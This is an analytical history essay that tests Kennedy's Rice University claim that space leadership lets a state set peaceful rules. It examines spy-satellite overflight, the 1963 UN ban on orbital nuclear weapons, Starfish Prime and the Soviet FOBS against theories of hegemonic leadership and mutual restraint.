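# Did technological leadership in space bring the power to set peaceful rules?

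## The claim and how to test it

On 12 September 1962, in a speech at Rice University in Houston, Texas, President John F. Kennedy argued that the United States had to lead in space if it wanted a say in whether space became a place of peace or of war. The speech is best known for its promise to send a man to the Moon within the decade. Kennedy made the argument about peace earlier in the speech, as one of his reasons for the effort.

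In *The Space Challenge*, Kennedy (1962) said that technology "has no conscience of its own", so people decide whether it does good or harm. He said the United States had vowed that no hostile power would govern space and that nobody would fill it with weapons of mass destruction, and that it could keep those vows only by being first. He argued that Americans needed "a position of pre-eminence" to "help decide whether this new ocean will be a sea of peace" or a theatre of war.

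Kennedy's claim is more careful than it sounds. He said the country could "help decide", which leaves room for others to have a say. His "only if" makes a lead necessary for that influence, but he did not promise that a lead would be enough. He also refused to leave the country unprotected against "the hostile misuse of space".

Kennedy did not explain how this would work. His speech did not mention a treaty, the United Nations, inspections or negotiations with the Soviet Union. A leading state might bargain from strength, set an example that others copy, convince rivals that competing is hopeless, or gather allies who vote with it. Kennedy did not choose among these. He did say that the chance for peaceful cooperation in space might never come again, and he acted on that before the United States had any lead in human spaceflight. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, he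 proposed a joint Moon mission to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the Moon goal, when Americans had only fifteen minutes of human spaceflight experience. Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy tried again at the United Nations in September 1963. The first offer suggests that he thought some agreement was possible before the United States took the lead.

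The general claim behind the speech is that the state which leads in a new domain of technology shapes the rules there, and can make them peaceful if it wants to. Writers still make versions of this claim. In *Kennedy's Moon Speech*, Bingen (2026) treats China as the rival the Soviet Union once was and argues that leadership in space brought advantages in security, technology and "global influence". Influence is less specific than the power to set rules, and whether one led to the other is what needs testing.

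### Satellites, borders and two treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union came out of the Second World War as the two strongest military powers, and by the 1950s both had nuclear weapons. Their rivalry, the Cold War, reached space in October 1957, when the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In April 1961 they put the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. These flights worried other governments both because of their symbolism and because a rocket that can launch a satellite is very similar to one that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent.

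A satellite stays up because it travels sideways very fast, nearly eight kilometres a second in a low orbit. It is falling all the time, but the Earth's surface curves away beneath it at the same rate. One circuit takes about ninety minutes. Meanwhile the Earth keeps turning, so each circuit crosses a different strip of ground, and a satellite whose path runs near the poles will pass over every country in the world. Its owner cannot steer it around a border as a pilot would. (Satellites far above the equator that keep pace with the Earth's rotation are an exception, but the early ones flew low.)

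This created an immediate legal problem. States control the airspace above their territory, but nobody had settled where airspace ends. Experts still disagree, with some putting the line at 100 kilometres and others at 80. A declassified paper from the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, quotes an official statement that the United States had not recognized "any top or upper limit to its sovereignty". If every government had taken that position and insisted on it, any satellite that passed over another country without permission would have violated that country's sovereignty.

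Much of the evidence on how states dealt with domains that no one yet controlled comes from two agreements. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve states, including both superpowers, reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space*. In it, states agreed, among other things, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

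### What counts as a rule, and what counts as peaceful

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that join it. A norm is a shared expectation about what states may do, whether or not it is written into law. Three months after the Rice speech, the UN General Assembly adopted *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1962), a resolution in which members recorded their belief that states should follow international law in space. Such resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding, so this one put a norm in writing without being a treaty. Other norms are unwritten. If one government flies satellites over another for years and nobody protests, people come to expect that this is allowed.

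Militarization means using space to support armed forces, for example with navigation satellites or spy satellites that photograph missile bases. Weaponization means placing weapons in space, or building weapons to attack objects there, such as a missile designed to destroy a satellite. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a satellite meant to repair or remove other satellites could also ram one. In *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, a glossary for diplomats, Azcárate Ortega and Samson (2023) report that states have no agreed definition of a space weapon, and that some languages have no separate word for weaponization, so speakers use "militarization" for both.

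From the beginning, even space hardware that looked harmless could have military uses. *Warning On Military Uses Of Outer Space*, a newspaper report of December 1962, reports that Australia's delegate, Sir James Plimsoll, told the United Nations that a satellite able to record data for peaceful purposes could do the same for military ones. In his speech, Kennedy praised the Transit satellites for helping "our ships at sea to steer a safer course", but the US Navy had developed Transit so that its missile submarines could fix their positions.

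Whether Transit was peaceful depends on what "peaceful purposes" means. Some governments read the phrase as non-military, which Azcárate Ortega and Samson note is its meaning in other areas of arms control. Many others, including the United States, read it as non-aggressive, so that a military satellite is acceptable as long as nobody uses it to attack. Most states have behaved as if the second reading were right, and armed forces now use satellites for tasks ranging from early warning of missile launches to battlefield targeting, usually without protest.

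The verdict on Kennedy's claim depends on whether "peaceful" means non-military or non-aggressive. Space had stopped being non-military before he spoke, but peace in the second sense could still be won. It is fairer to judge him by the second sense, since he plainly did not think Transit broke his vow. But that sense also suited the United States, which had a great many military satellites, and this matters when American officials describe the outcome as peace.

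### Ahead in what?

"Pre-eminence" is hard to define because a country can lead in at least three ways. It can achieve public firsts, such as the first satellite or the first person in orbit. It can have satellites and weapons that are more useful militarily. Or it can have more overall capacity, meaning the rockets, laboratories, engineers and money that produce results for decades.

In 1962 different measures of leadership favored different countries. Kennedy told his audience that some 40 of the 45 or more satellites launched in the previous nineteen months were American, and more sophisticated than the Soviet ones. He also admitted that in manned flight "we are behind and will be behind for some time". In the United Nations' *First Committee, 1213th Meeting* (1961), the delegate of Byelorussia, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, called the Soviet Union "the leading country in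 space exploration". By public firsts he was right. Both powers claimed to lead and to want peace. A March 1962 record from COPUOS, the UN committee where diplomats negotiated most space law, contains a Soviet argument nearly the same as Kennedy's: having put the first man into space, the Soviet Union stood ready to join forces with other countries for peaceful purposes.

Kennedy and James Webb, the head of NASA, could not agree on the word either. They met ten weeks after the speech to discuss whether the agency needed another $400 million. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy wanted everything NASA did tied to reaching the Moon before the Russians. Webb asked why it couldn't be tied to pre-eminence in space. Kennedy answered that Americans had been claiming pre-eminence for five years and "nobody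 believes it". He knew that the United States had launched two or three times as many satellites as the Soviets and was ahead scientifically, but the world had noticed their big booster rocket. He added that he was "not that interested in space" and that the only justification for such spending was to show that the United States had started behind and passed the Soviets.

Webb gave his side in a letter of 30 November, which NASA has published. He took pre-eminence to mean competence across the whole field, and wrote that the Moon landing "will not by itself create the pre-eminent position we seek". In his assessment, the United States clearly led in geophysics, solar physics and the study of interplanetary space. Although he had every reason to flatter his own agency's record, he acknowledged that the Soviets had "a definite lead" in space biology and in lunar and planetary science.

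Militarily useful systems are a separate case, partly because governments hid them. American spy satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in 1960. However much they mattered to the country's planners, they did nothing for its public standing because they were secret. The Moon programme was public but had no clear military use. In a September 1963 recording released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy told Webb that they needed to attach a military use to their space spending, or it would "look like a stunt".

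A loose definition of leadership would make the claim impossible to refute, because someone defending it could cite satellite numbers when those favoured the United States and the Moon landing when that looked better. Different kinds of lead also probably bring different kinds of influence. A string of public firsts might win over undecided governments at the United Nations, but it is hard to see why it would persuade a rival to give up a weapon. The military balance would probably matter more to that decision.

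### Four tests

Four questions make the claim precise enough to check against particular rules.

1. *Was the state ahead when governments made the rule?* The answer has to give a date and say what the state was ahead in. A lead that came two years after the signing cannot explain the signing.

2. *Did the rule follow its wishes?* The way to find out is to compare what each government asked for beforehand with what they all accepted. If the rival had asked for the same thing, the match tells us little about the leader's power.

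3. *Did the rule cost it anything it wanted?* A state that bans something it never meant to build has given up nothing, and the ban may not have made anyone safer. Where the leader did give something up, there are two quite different explanations. Others may have had enough leverage to extract it. Or the leader may have chosen lock-in, accepting limits while ahead so that they would still bind its rivals once the lead had shrunk.

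4. *Did the rule last when power shifted?* If a rule depends on the leader's strength, it should weaken as that strength fades or as new powers arrive. A rule that survives was either locked in well or never depended on the leader in the first place, and the third test helps to tell which.

One success, even a large one, cannot show whether Kennedy's claim is right. Suppose that the United States was ahead in 1967 and that the Outer Space Treaty gave it what it wanted. The American lead could explain that result, but so could both superpowers' fear of nuclear war and the years the United Nations had spent working on principles for space. These explanations fit the result equally well, and we cannot observe what would have happened if the Soviet Union had been ahead.

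Kennedy said "only if", so cases in which the United States won peaceful rules without being clearly ahead could prove him wrong. The general version adds that leaders do shape the rules. Evidence against it would be a long period in which one state was far ahead and either wanted a rule and failed to get it, or could have had one and didn't try. It might not try because it saw less need for rules than when the race was close.

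There are three main explanations for the rules that govern space. The first is that the United States, as the leader, was strong enough to write terms that suited it, and others went along. The second is that the superpowers feared each other, and each gave up weapons in orbit because it expected that the other could cancel any gain from them. The third is that many states made law early through the United Nations, which set expectations before the weapons were ready and made them harder to deploy later.

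Historians do not always separate these explanations, and they may have good reason not to. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025) gives most of the credit to an old and widespread belief that space should be a "sanctuary" from war, which is closest to the third explanation. But it also lists why hard-headed American officials found the idea attractive: it made their country look responsible, it let them spy on the Soviet Union safely by satellite, and they judged that an arms race in space would not have made the United States any safer.

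## First view: the leading power writes the rules

Anyone who thinks the United States got its way in space because it led has to explain how leadership lets a state set rules. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations, mostly from the history of trade, money and peace settlements. The best known is hegemonic stability theory. Its supporters believe that an open, orderly international system needs a hegemon, a state far more powerful than the others, to keep it going.

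### From a lead to a rule

The theory began with the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s became so severe because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Steadying it required a country to keep buying foreign goods, keep lending abroad in bad times and get cash to banks in a panic. Countries benefit from this whether or not they help pay for it, so each is tempted to leave it to someone else. A very large state may gain so much that it will bear the whole cost. In Kindleberger's account, then, a leader maintains international order by paying for it. It is less clear why there must be only one leader, since two large states might each gain enough to share the cost.

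Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, took a less favorable view of leading states. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that a dominant state makes rules to suit itself, and that others go along partly because it controls access to things they need, such as markets, technology and protection. They also go along because of its prestige, by which he meant a reputation for power, since a state that everyone believes to be strong seldom has to prove it. Kennedy was worried about prestige in much this sense when he told Webb that nobody believed the American claim to pre-eminence. Gilpin expected trouble once power shifted, because a rising state would want its own rules.

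Robert Keohane amended this view in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that a hegemon can help create a regime, a set of rules and expectations for one area of policy, but denied that the regime must collapse when the hegemon weakens. When rules work, governments know what to expect from each other, can spot cheating more easily and don't have to bargain afresh over every dispute. They may keep the existing rules because replacements are hard to build. If Keohane is right, a rule that outlasts American superiority could still have started as an American rule.

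In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that power decides which agreement governments adopt. Governments often have several workable agreements to choose from, all of them better than no agreement. These lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing, so governments quarrel over which one to choose.

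Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule allowing satellites to photograph any country is worth 3 to the United States and 1 to the Soviet Union, and that the values are reversed for a rule requiring the photographed country's consent. If the two countries fail to agree and attack each other's satellites, both get 0. Both prefer either rule to conflict, but each prefers a different rule. Now suppose that the United States can start flying satellites without an agreement. The Soviet Union must then choose between accepting the American rule, worth 1, and conflict, worth 0. It will probably object but accept the rule. A state that can act first and alone sets a precedent without having to persuade anyone that its rule is fairer.

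John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), asked why the winners of great wars sometimes accept limits on their own power. The reasoning behind lock-in is that a leader that bullies other states must keep enforcing its demands, and gives weaker states a reason to combine against it. It can instead tie itself to institutions in which others have a say, in return for their lasting cooperation. Ikenberry thought democracies could make such promises more believable, because outsiders can watch how they make decisions.

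The best evidence that the leading power could set the rules in space is the freedom to fly spy satellites. The United States wanted that freedom before it had any satellites, and got it even though the Soviet Union tried to outlaw them.

### A science satellite with a second purpose

American leaders in the early 1950s knew very little about Soviet forces and feared a surprise nuclear attack. The historian R. Cargill Hall writes in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* that intelligence officers were still searching captured German files for aerial photographs from the early 1940s. Engineers at RAND, a research group that worked for the Air Force, thought a satellite could do much better. In March 1954 they estimated that one satellite with a television camera could produce 30 million pictures in a year.

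In January 1956 the US Air Force began releasing 516 balloons with automatic cameras from Western Europe to drift across the Soviet Union. It recovered 44 of the camera packages. The Soviets protested strongly, and President Eisenhower cancelled the programme on 6 February. Hall considers the balloons a clear violation of Soviet sovereignty under law that the United States had accepted.

A panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already proposed a way to spare satellites the same trouble. In February 1955 it recommended launching a small scientific satellite to establish "freedom of space" in international law, so that military satellites could follow. Scientists separately wanted such a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. The programme's U.S. National Committee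 approved the project on 18 May, according to its *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955). The committee intended to let other participating countries inspect the satellite and track it in flight.

Two days later the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, had before it a draft policy, NSC 5520. Its main author, Donald Quarles, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that a small scientific satellite would "provide a test of the principle" of freedom of space, and that early studies had found no legal obstacle to launching one. He recommended launching under international scientific auspices to emphasize the peaceful purpose, provided that the arrangement left the United States free to pursue other satellites and avoided implying that countries under the satellite's path had to consent first. The council endorsed the policy on 26 May and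 Eisenhower approved it the next day. Hall calls the scientific satellite a "stalking horse" for the spy satellites.

Eisenhower made his better-known offer about overflight two months later, at the Geneva summit. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* of 21 July 1955, he proposed that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The proposal, which became known as Open Skies, resembles the bargain that Ikenberry describes, since the stronger side offered to open itself to the same inspection it asked of the weaker. The exchange would have favored the United States, though, because Soviet diplomats could already learn a great deal about it from newspapers and road maps. Khrushchev treated the proposal as a plan for spying. In November his foreign minister, Vyacheslav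 Molotov, was willing to consider aerial photography only at the final stage of disarmament.

The United States sought Soviet consent to overflight through Open Skies, and NSC 5520 was its plan for overflight without that consent. On 28 July, a week after the Geneva speech, the White House announced the satellite at a briefing. Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty (1955), presented it as the American contribution to the Geophysical Year in *Statement by James C. Hagerty*, the formal text dated the next day.

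### The Soviets set the precedent

The Soviets achieved the plan's aim for the United States when they launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, before any American satellite was ready. Four days later, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, Quarles summed up a talk with the president by saying that the Russians had done the United States "a good turn, unintentionally". The National Security Council (1957) records that he repeated the point at a meeting on 10 October. One American aim, he said, had been to establish that outer space was international, and the Soviets had "proved very helpful". Their satellite had flown over practically every nation on earth and nobody had protested.

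Sputnik probably did more to establish freedom of overflight than an American satellite would have. The technical annex to NSC 5520 describes a launch from Florida into an orbit reaching 35 degrees north and south of the equator. Almost all of the Soviet Union lies farther north, so such a satellite would have crossed India and much of Africa without testing the Soviet attitude to overflight. Sputnik's much steeper orbit took it over both superpowers, which left the Soviets in a poor position to argue that a satellite needs permission to pass overhead.

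Being second may also have spared the Americans a fight over satellite overflight. A White House memorandum attached to NSC 5520 had predicted that Soviet propagandists would seize on anything discreditable in an American success, and had noted that the legal questions were entirely new. If the first satellite had been American, Khrushchev might well have called it an intruder, though nobody can know. The same memorandum described the satellite race as one "we cannot afford to lose", but losing it worked out rather well for the United States, at least on overflight.

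Governments' silence after Sputnik proved less than Quarles hoped, however. Sputnik was a scientific satellite, launched in a year when scientific bodies had publicly asked governments to consider launching satellites. A government that didn't object had accepted a harmless satellite overhead, but had not agreed that later satellites could carry cameras.

On 7 February 1958 Killian and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, brought Eisenhower a proposal for a satellite that would circle the Earth three times and then eject a capsule of film. The White House's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) notes that the satellite would send out no electronic signals. The proposal became Corona, the first successful spy satellite programme. After more than a year of failures, an Air Force plane caught the first capsule of exposed film over the Pacific on 19 August 1960.

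On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2, an American spy plane, deep inside their territory, and Eisenhower then ended the flights over the Soviet Union. The Corona satellites took the same kind of photograph for the same people. The law was clearer for aircraft, but the Soviets could also reach the U-2 with a missile, and in 1960 they could not reach a satellite.

### The Soviet attempt at a ban

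By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating at the United Nations over what states could do in space, and Kennedy's government was worried about its spy satellites. On 26 May, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), Kennedy pointed out that the talks raised the question of which uses of space were legitimate, and in particular whether satellite reconnaissance was. Officials answered in July with an 18-point policy. According to an NRO summary, its aims included keeping the freedom to fly spy satellites "unilaterally" and preventing other countries from interfering with them politically or physically.

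The political interference came on 10 September, two days before Kennedy spoke at Rice. The Soviet delegate gave COPUOS a draft declaration of principles, which appears in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962). Its eighth point called the use of satellites to collect intelligence on foreign territory "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". Yet its second point declared space free for all states to explore and use, and closed to claims of sovereignty. The Soviets now accepted that satellites could pass overhead, but objected to their use for spying.

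The committee could not agree. *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, reported that the Soviets were still pressing for the clause on spying in April 1963. They later dropped it. Sam Black, a researcher at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, dates the change to October 1963, when the Soviets stopped arguing that satellites and aircraft deserved the same legal treatment. In December the General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for space, after a committee process that the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* traces through five drafts from four states. The declaration has no clause on spying, but it keeps most of the other provisions in the Soviet draft, which counts against the view that the Americans simply dictated it.

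### How much did American power explain?

If the test is whose wishes prevailed, this is a strong case, because the superpowers asked for opposite rules and the outcome matched what the United States wanted. The United States was also ahead in the relevant technology by 1963, since it had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit for three years.

If the leader in public firsts wrote the rules, the Soviets should have written them. The precedent for overflight dates from 1957, when they had the better rockets and the only satellite. Two years later, a policy paper in the CIA's *December 29, 1959 Meeting of the National Aeronautics and Space Council* (1959) credited them with the first satellite, the first probe to reach escape velocity, the first hard landing on the Moon and the first pictures of its far side.

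The Soviet change of mind may also have needed little American pressure, because the Soviet Union had begun flying spy satellites of its own. In the invented numbers above, the value of open photography to the Soviets may have risen from 1 towards 3, leaving little to disagree about. But the dates do not fit this explanation perfectly. Kosmos 4, the first successful Soviet photographic satellite, flew in April 1962, five months before the Soviets proposed the ban. They may have needed time to learn whether the system was dependable, or they may have seen the clause mainly as propaganda or as something to trade. Relations were also improving, and in August 1963 the superpowers signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. We cannot tell from the sequence of events which of these mattered most.

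Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, read the whole episode differently. They point out that each superpower at first feared that the other would claim jurisdiction over space and declare overflight illegal. Both eventually accepted free passage with little discussion, because national borders make no practical sense at orbital height and each had to tolerate the other's satellites to protect its own. They call this mutual concession "largely spontaneous". That describes what happened after Sputnik well, but it is less convincing for satellite cameras, which the two sides argued over for at least a year.

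The American lead probably mattered most in the argument over satellite cameras, where it worked through precedent. Corona was already flying, the Americans had no intention of stopping, and the Soviets could not yet force them to, so a rule requiring consent was never really possible. This is the kind of power Krasner described. He put remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from orbit, among the fields where no regime formed because power was too uneven and agreement on principles too weak. States that could take pictures took them, and that practice does meet the looser standard of a norm.

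The other mechanisms had less effect. The United States paid for scientific satellites and promised to share their findings with every country, but there is no sign that this persuaded anyone to accept the secret ones. In October 1957 it was the Soviet Union that offered access, proposing to carry American instruments on one of its satellites. Quarles told the council that the government was inclined to "find a good reason to refuse", since American instruments were better and the United States would lose more than it gained.

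American restraint played some part. In February 1960 Eisenhower's advisers discussed a system for destroying satellites, and his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, doubted whether the country should build it. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he reminded the group that the United States had supported peaceful uses of space under definitions that permitted spy satellites. Gordon Gray, the national security adviser, wanted to emphasize inspection over shooting satellites down. He said the Soviets already knew a great deal about the United States, so satellite reconnaissance mattered little to them but enormously to the Americans. The United States was an open society and lost very little by tolerating Soviet satellites, so its restraint was self-interested and quite different from the lock-in that Ikenberry describes.

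### Is freedom to spy a peaceful norm?

Kistiakowsky's remark shows that American officials chose a meaning of "peaceful" with their own spy satellites in mind. That is a reason to distrust the label, but the satellites may still have made war less likely. A government that can count its rival's missiles has less cause to assume the worst, and a surprise attack is harder to prepare unseen. Photographs from orbit also made arms control practical. In the 1972 agreements limiting missiles and missile defences, the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's means of checking compliance, which included satellites. In *The Province of All Mankind*, Buono judges that passive satellites "did more to temper the Cold War than escalate it".

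But a photograph of a missile base can also be used to target it. In Hall's account, General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the Army Air Forces, told the secretary of war in November 1945 that the country needed continuous knowledge of its enemies as a warning of attack. He added that future targets might be as small as a missile launching site, and that finding them would take "exact intelligence information". A rule that protects the satellite protects both warning and targeting, because nobody on the ground can tell which purpose the pictures will serve.

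The norm is peaceful in the sense of non-aggressive, but plainly not in the sense of non-military. It also permits an activity rather than prohibiting one. The United States asked the Soviet Union to leave American satellites alone, when the Soviets had no reliable way to interfere with them and were starting to want the same protection. Kennedy's vow to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space was harder to fulfill, because other governments had to give up a weapon they might be able to build. The superpowers did renounce bombs in orbit, but a precedent set by one side's satellites could not have been enough to bring that about, because each side needed the other to hold back.

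## Second view: rivals agreed because neither could gain

In October 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union backed a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1967 they made the promise binding in the Outer Space Treaty. Several scholars doubt that American leadership had much to do with either step. They argue, for different reasons, that the superpowers gave up weapons that would have done neither of them much good.

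The historian Walter McDougall, best known for *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), is the most dismissive of the treaty. He accepted that it helped space develop in an orderly way and opened it to poorer countries. But he thought it was "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space, according to *The Province of All Mankind*. He mocked diplomats for celebrating as if the treaty had stopped astronauts and cosmonauts from fighting a colonial war on the Moon. In his view, the superpowers had promised not to do things that neither was about to do.

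The political scientist Everett Dolman thinks the treaty did have an effect but served a competitive purpose. He calls it a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that bought the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. If he is right, the United States wanted rules partly because it was afraid of falling behind. That is nearly the reverse of Kennedy's argument that the country had to get ahead first.

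Gallagher and Steinbruner explained free passage for satellites by the physical facts of orbit, and they make a similar argument about weapons. They think the United States and the Soviet Union wanted space mainly for watching each other and for warning of attack, and so closed off "unattractive avenues for military competition". For example, the United States considered using nuclear missiles against satellites, but then learned that the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics, would damage American satellites as well as Soviet ones. But they also write that, over the longer run, the United States "used its dominant position" to win rules that served its own interests and also benefited others.

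The political scientist James Clay Moltz, in *The Politics of Space Security*, puts more weight on learning. Nobody owns the orbits that satellites use, and a state that fills them with radiation or wreckage harms every user, including itself. Moltz calls such damage a "collective bad". The superpowers had to learn about this shared harm for themselves, and he doesn't think they were bound to do so. If their leaders had communicated worse, or if one side had tried to seize an advantage, the superpowers might have kept putting weapons in space until it was useless for anything else.

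### The explosion over the Pacific

In Moltz's account, a nuclear test did the most to teach them. In late 1957 the physicist Nicholas Christofilos suggested that if a bomb exploded high enough, the Earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons it gave off. They would form a shell of radiation around the planet, which might disable incoming missiles. Three small American tests in 1958 confirmed that the field trapped the electrons.

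On 9 July 1962 the United States carried out a much bigger test, Starfish Prime. A rocket launched from Johnston Island in the Pacific carried a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb to an altitude of about 400 kilometres, where it exploded. The explosion put out hundreds of streetlamps on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, about 900 miles away. Electrons from the explosion joined the Earth's natural radiation belts and damaged the solar cells of satellites that passed through them. *The Province of All Mankind* lists at least six damaged satellites, including the Soviet Kosmos 5, the American communications satellite Telstar 1 and Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1. Another was a Transit, the type of navigation satellite that Kennedy praised at Rice two months later.

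The results worried Kennedy, who had committed to reaching the Moon. At a meeting less than a month after the test, he asked whether more explosions would make the journey impossible. He also said there was little use in telling the Russians about the electron problem and then adding more electrons.

Moltz's account fits Kennedy better than it fits the armed forces of either country. Moltz (2007) acknowledges in *The Past, Present, and Future of Space Security* that both sides went on testing after Starfish Prime. In late October, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets exploded two 300-kiloton warheads high above Kazakhstan, and the electromagnetic pulse from one of them started a fire that burned down a power plant. American officers had wanted to know, among other things, whether a nuclear explosion could cripple satellites, and they had learned that it could. The Air Force used the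 results to justify Program 437, a system for destroying satellites with nuclear-armed missiles. Kennedy gave it top priority in August 1963.

In the same month, the superpowers and Britain signed the nuclear test ban. After years of deadlock, the final talks took only ten days. The negotiators left out underground tests, so each side could check compliance with its own instruments, without admitting foreign inspectors. Damage to satellites was one reason for the treaty, but public fear of radioactive fallout was older and probably stronger. The missile crisis had also frightened both governments. *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the treaty as an act of strategic restraint as well as an environmental measure.

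### Why orbit is a bad place for a bomb

The test ban stopped governments from testing bombs in space, but not from keeping bombs there to use against cities. Moltz's argument about radiation is much weaker here, since a bomb dropped from orbit would go off near the ground. The better explanation is that an orbiting bomb was worse than a missile for most of what military planners wanted.

A bomb released from a satellite has the satellite's speed, so it stays in orbit beside it until a rocket slows it down. Robert Buchheim of RAND told a congressional committee that bringing a bomb straight down on a target would take a prohibitive amount of propulsion, but that the problem became reasonable if the bomb had several thousand miles in which to descend. A long, shallow descent makes accuracy harder, though, and at orbital speed, firing the rocket one second late moves the point of impact by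 about eight kilometres.

A satellite in low orbit also spends most of its time out of reach of any particular target. A government that wanted to be able to strike Moscow at any moment would need many of them, whereas a missile in a silo is always within range. A satellite also depends on a radio link for its orders, follows a path that an enemy can predict, and cannot be repaired in orbit. In a 1962 estimate, the CIA judged that orbital weapons would compare badly with missiles in accuracy, reaction time, choice of targets and vulnerability until the end of the decade. Eisenhower's scientists had told the public in 1958 that using satellites as bombers would be "clumsy and ineffective."

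The weapon did have serious defenders. Some argued that bombs in orbit would survive a surprise attack, so a president who received a warning could wait to find out whether it was real. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading nuclear strategist, did not expect orbital bombs to replace missiles or bombers, but he thought they might make Khrushchev less confident that he could get away with a first strike. He blamed the public outcry against them on "intellectual laziness".

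### The agreement of October 1963

Although nuclear weapons in space looked unpromising, agreeing to ban them took about eighteen months. In the spring of 1962 Canada surprised American negotiators by proposing a ban that did not depend on wider disarmament. Kennedy's officials first advised him to oppose the proposal because it lacked inspections. He asked whether a simple declaration, with each side monitoring the other by its own means, might be in the American interest.

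The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, objected to banning orbital weapons without inspections. They thought such weapons might soon be competitive with missiles. They argued that the ban would set a bad precedent and let the Soviets develop an orbital weapon in secret, without fear that the Americans would overtake them. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October 1962. But when American officials approached the Soviets on 17 October, the Soviets replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

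Eleven months later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to agree "here and now". The drawbacks of orbital bombs had not changed, so they cannot explain why the Soviets refused in 1962 and accepted in 1963. The missile crisis and the test ban probably explain part of the change. The Soviets were also starting to value their own spy satellites. The Americans wanted a ban partly because it would mark bombs in orbit as aggressive and make spy satellites look peaceful by contrast.

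*Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records a meeting of senior American officials on 8 October 1963 to settle the terms of a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. General Hamlett, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said they had wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, firmly rejected this. He said that if the United States could not answer yes when asked whether the ban covered all nuclear weapons, it "had better not go into the arrangement at all", and Hamlett agreed.

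The Joint Chiefs, who had complained a year earlier that a ban would lack inspections, now opposed accepting inspections in this case. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said the United States could still watch for new objects, since so few were in orbit that the appearance of 100 to 500 would be reason to worry. It might miss a few bombs but would notice a force large enough to matter. Officials who accepted such a rough check presumably thought that a little cheating would not do much harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) points out that verification is more attainable now than in the 1960s.

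The General Assembly adopted the ban by acclamation as resolution 1884 on 17 October 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The resolution called on states not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. Kennedy preferred a non-binding resolution because a formal agreement would have caused trouble with Congress. His officials also planned a public statement that would let the United States reopen the question if circumstances changed. That plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States was trying to secure a lasting rule while it was ahead.

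### The weapon the Soviets kept

The Soviet Union had meanwhile been working on a more practical orbital weapon, the fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. It would send a warhead into an orbit as low as 125 miles and bring it down before it had completed one full circuit. An ordinary long-range missile climbs to between 600 and 1,200 miles, where radar can see it from far off, so the lower path would cut the warning time, normally about fifteen minutes. Khrushchev boasted that the enemy would expect the weapon at the front door and it would come through the window. The warhead could take the longer route over the South Pole and avoid the American radars in Alaska, Greenland and England.

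Soviet engineers produced three designs, the first begun in 1961. *The Province of All Mankind* records that the military successfully tested the system two days before the Soviet ambassador signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. According to The Space Review, the Soviets deployed it in 1968 and insisted that it did not break the treaty because it would not complete an orbit, and this interpretation prevailed.

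FOBS is good evidence for McDougall's view. The Soviets accepted a ban on an orbital weapon that was of little use to them and kept FOBS, which could get around American radar. They retired it within twenty years and never put a warhead in orbit. That is only weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, though, because testing a rocket doesn't require a live warhead and the system was meant for use in a nuclear war.

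### An illustration with invented numbers

Two rivals can both want a ban on space weapons when neither is ahead. Suppose that each can deploy a weapon at a cost of 2, and that each gains 4 from its own weapon and loses 4 to its rival's. Deploying is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 − 2 = 2 by deploying and 0 by holding back. If the rival deploys, the state gets 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 by deploying and −4 by holding back. Without a ban, both therefore deploy and end up with −2 each, whereas each would have 0 if neither deployed.

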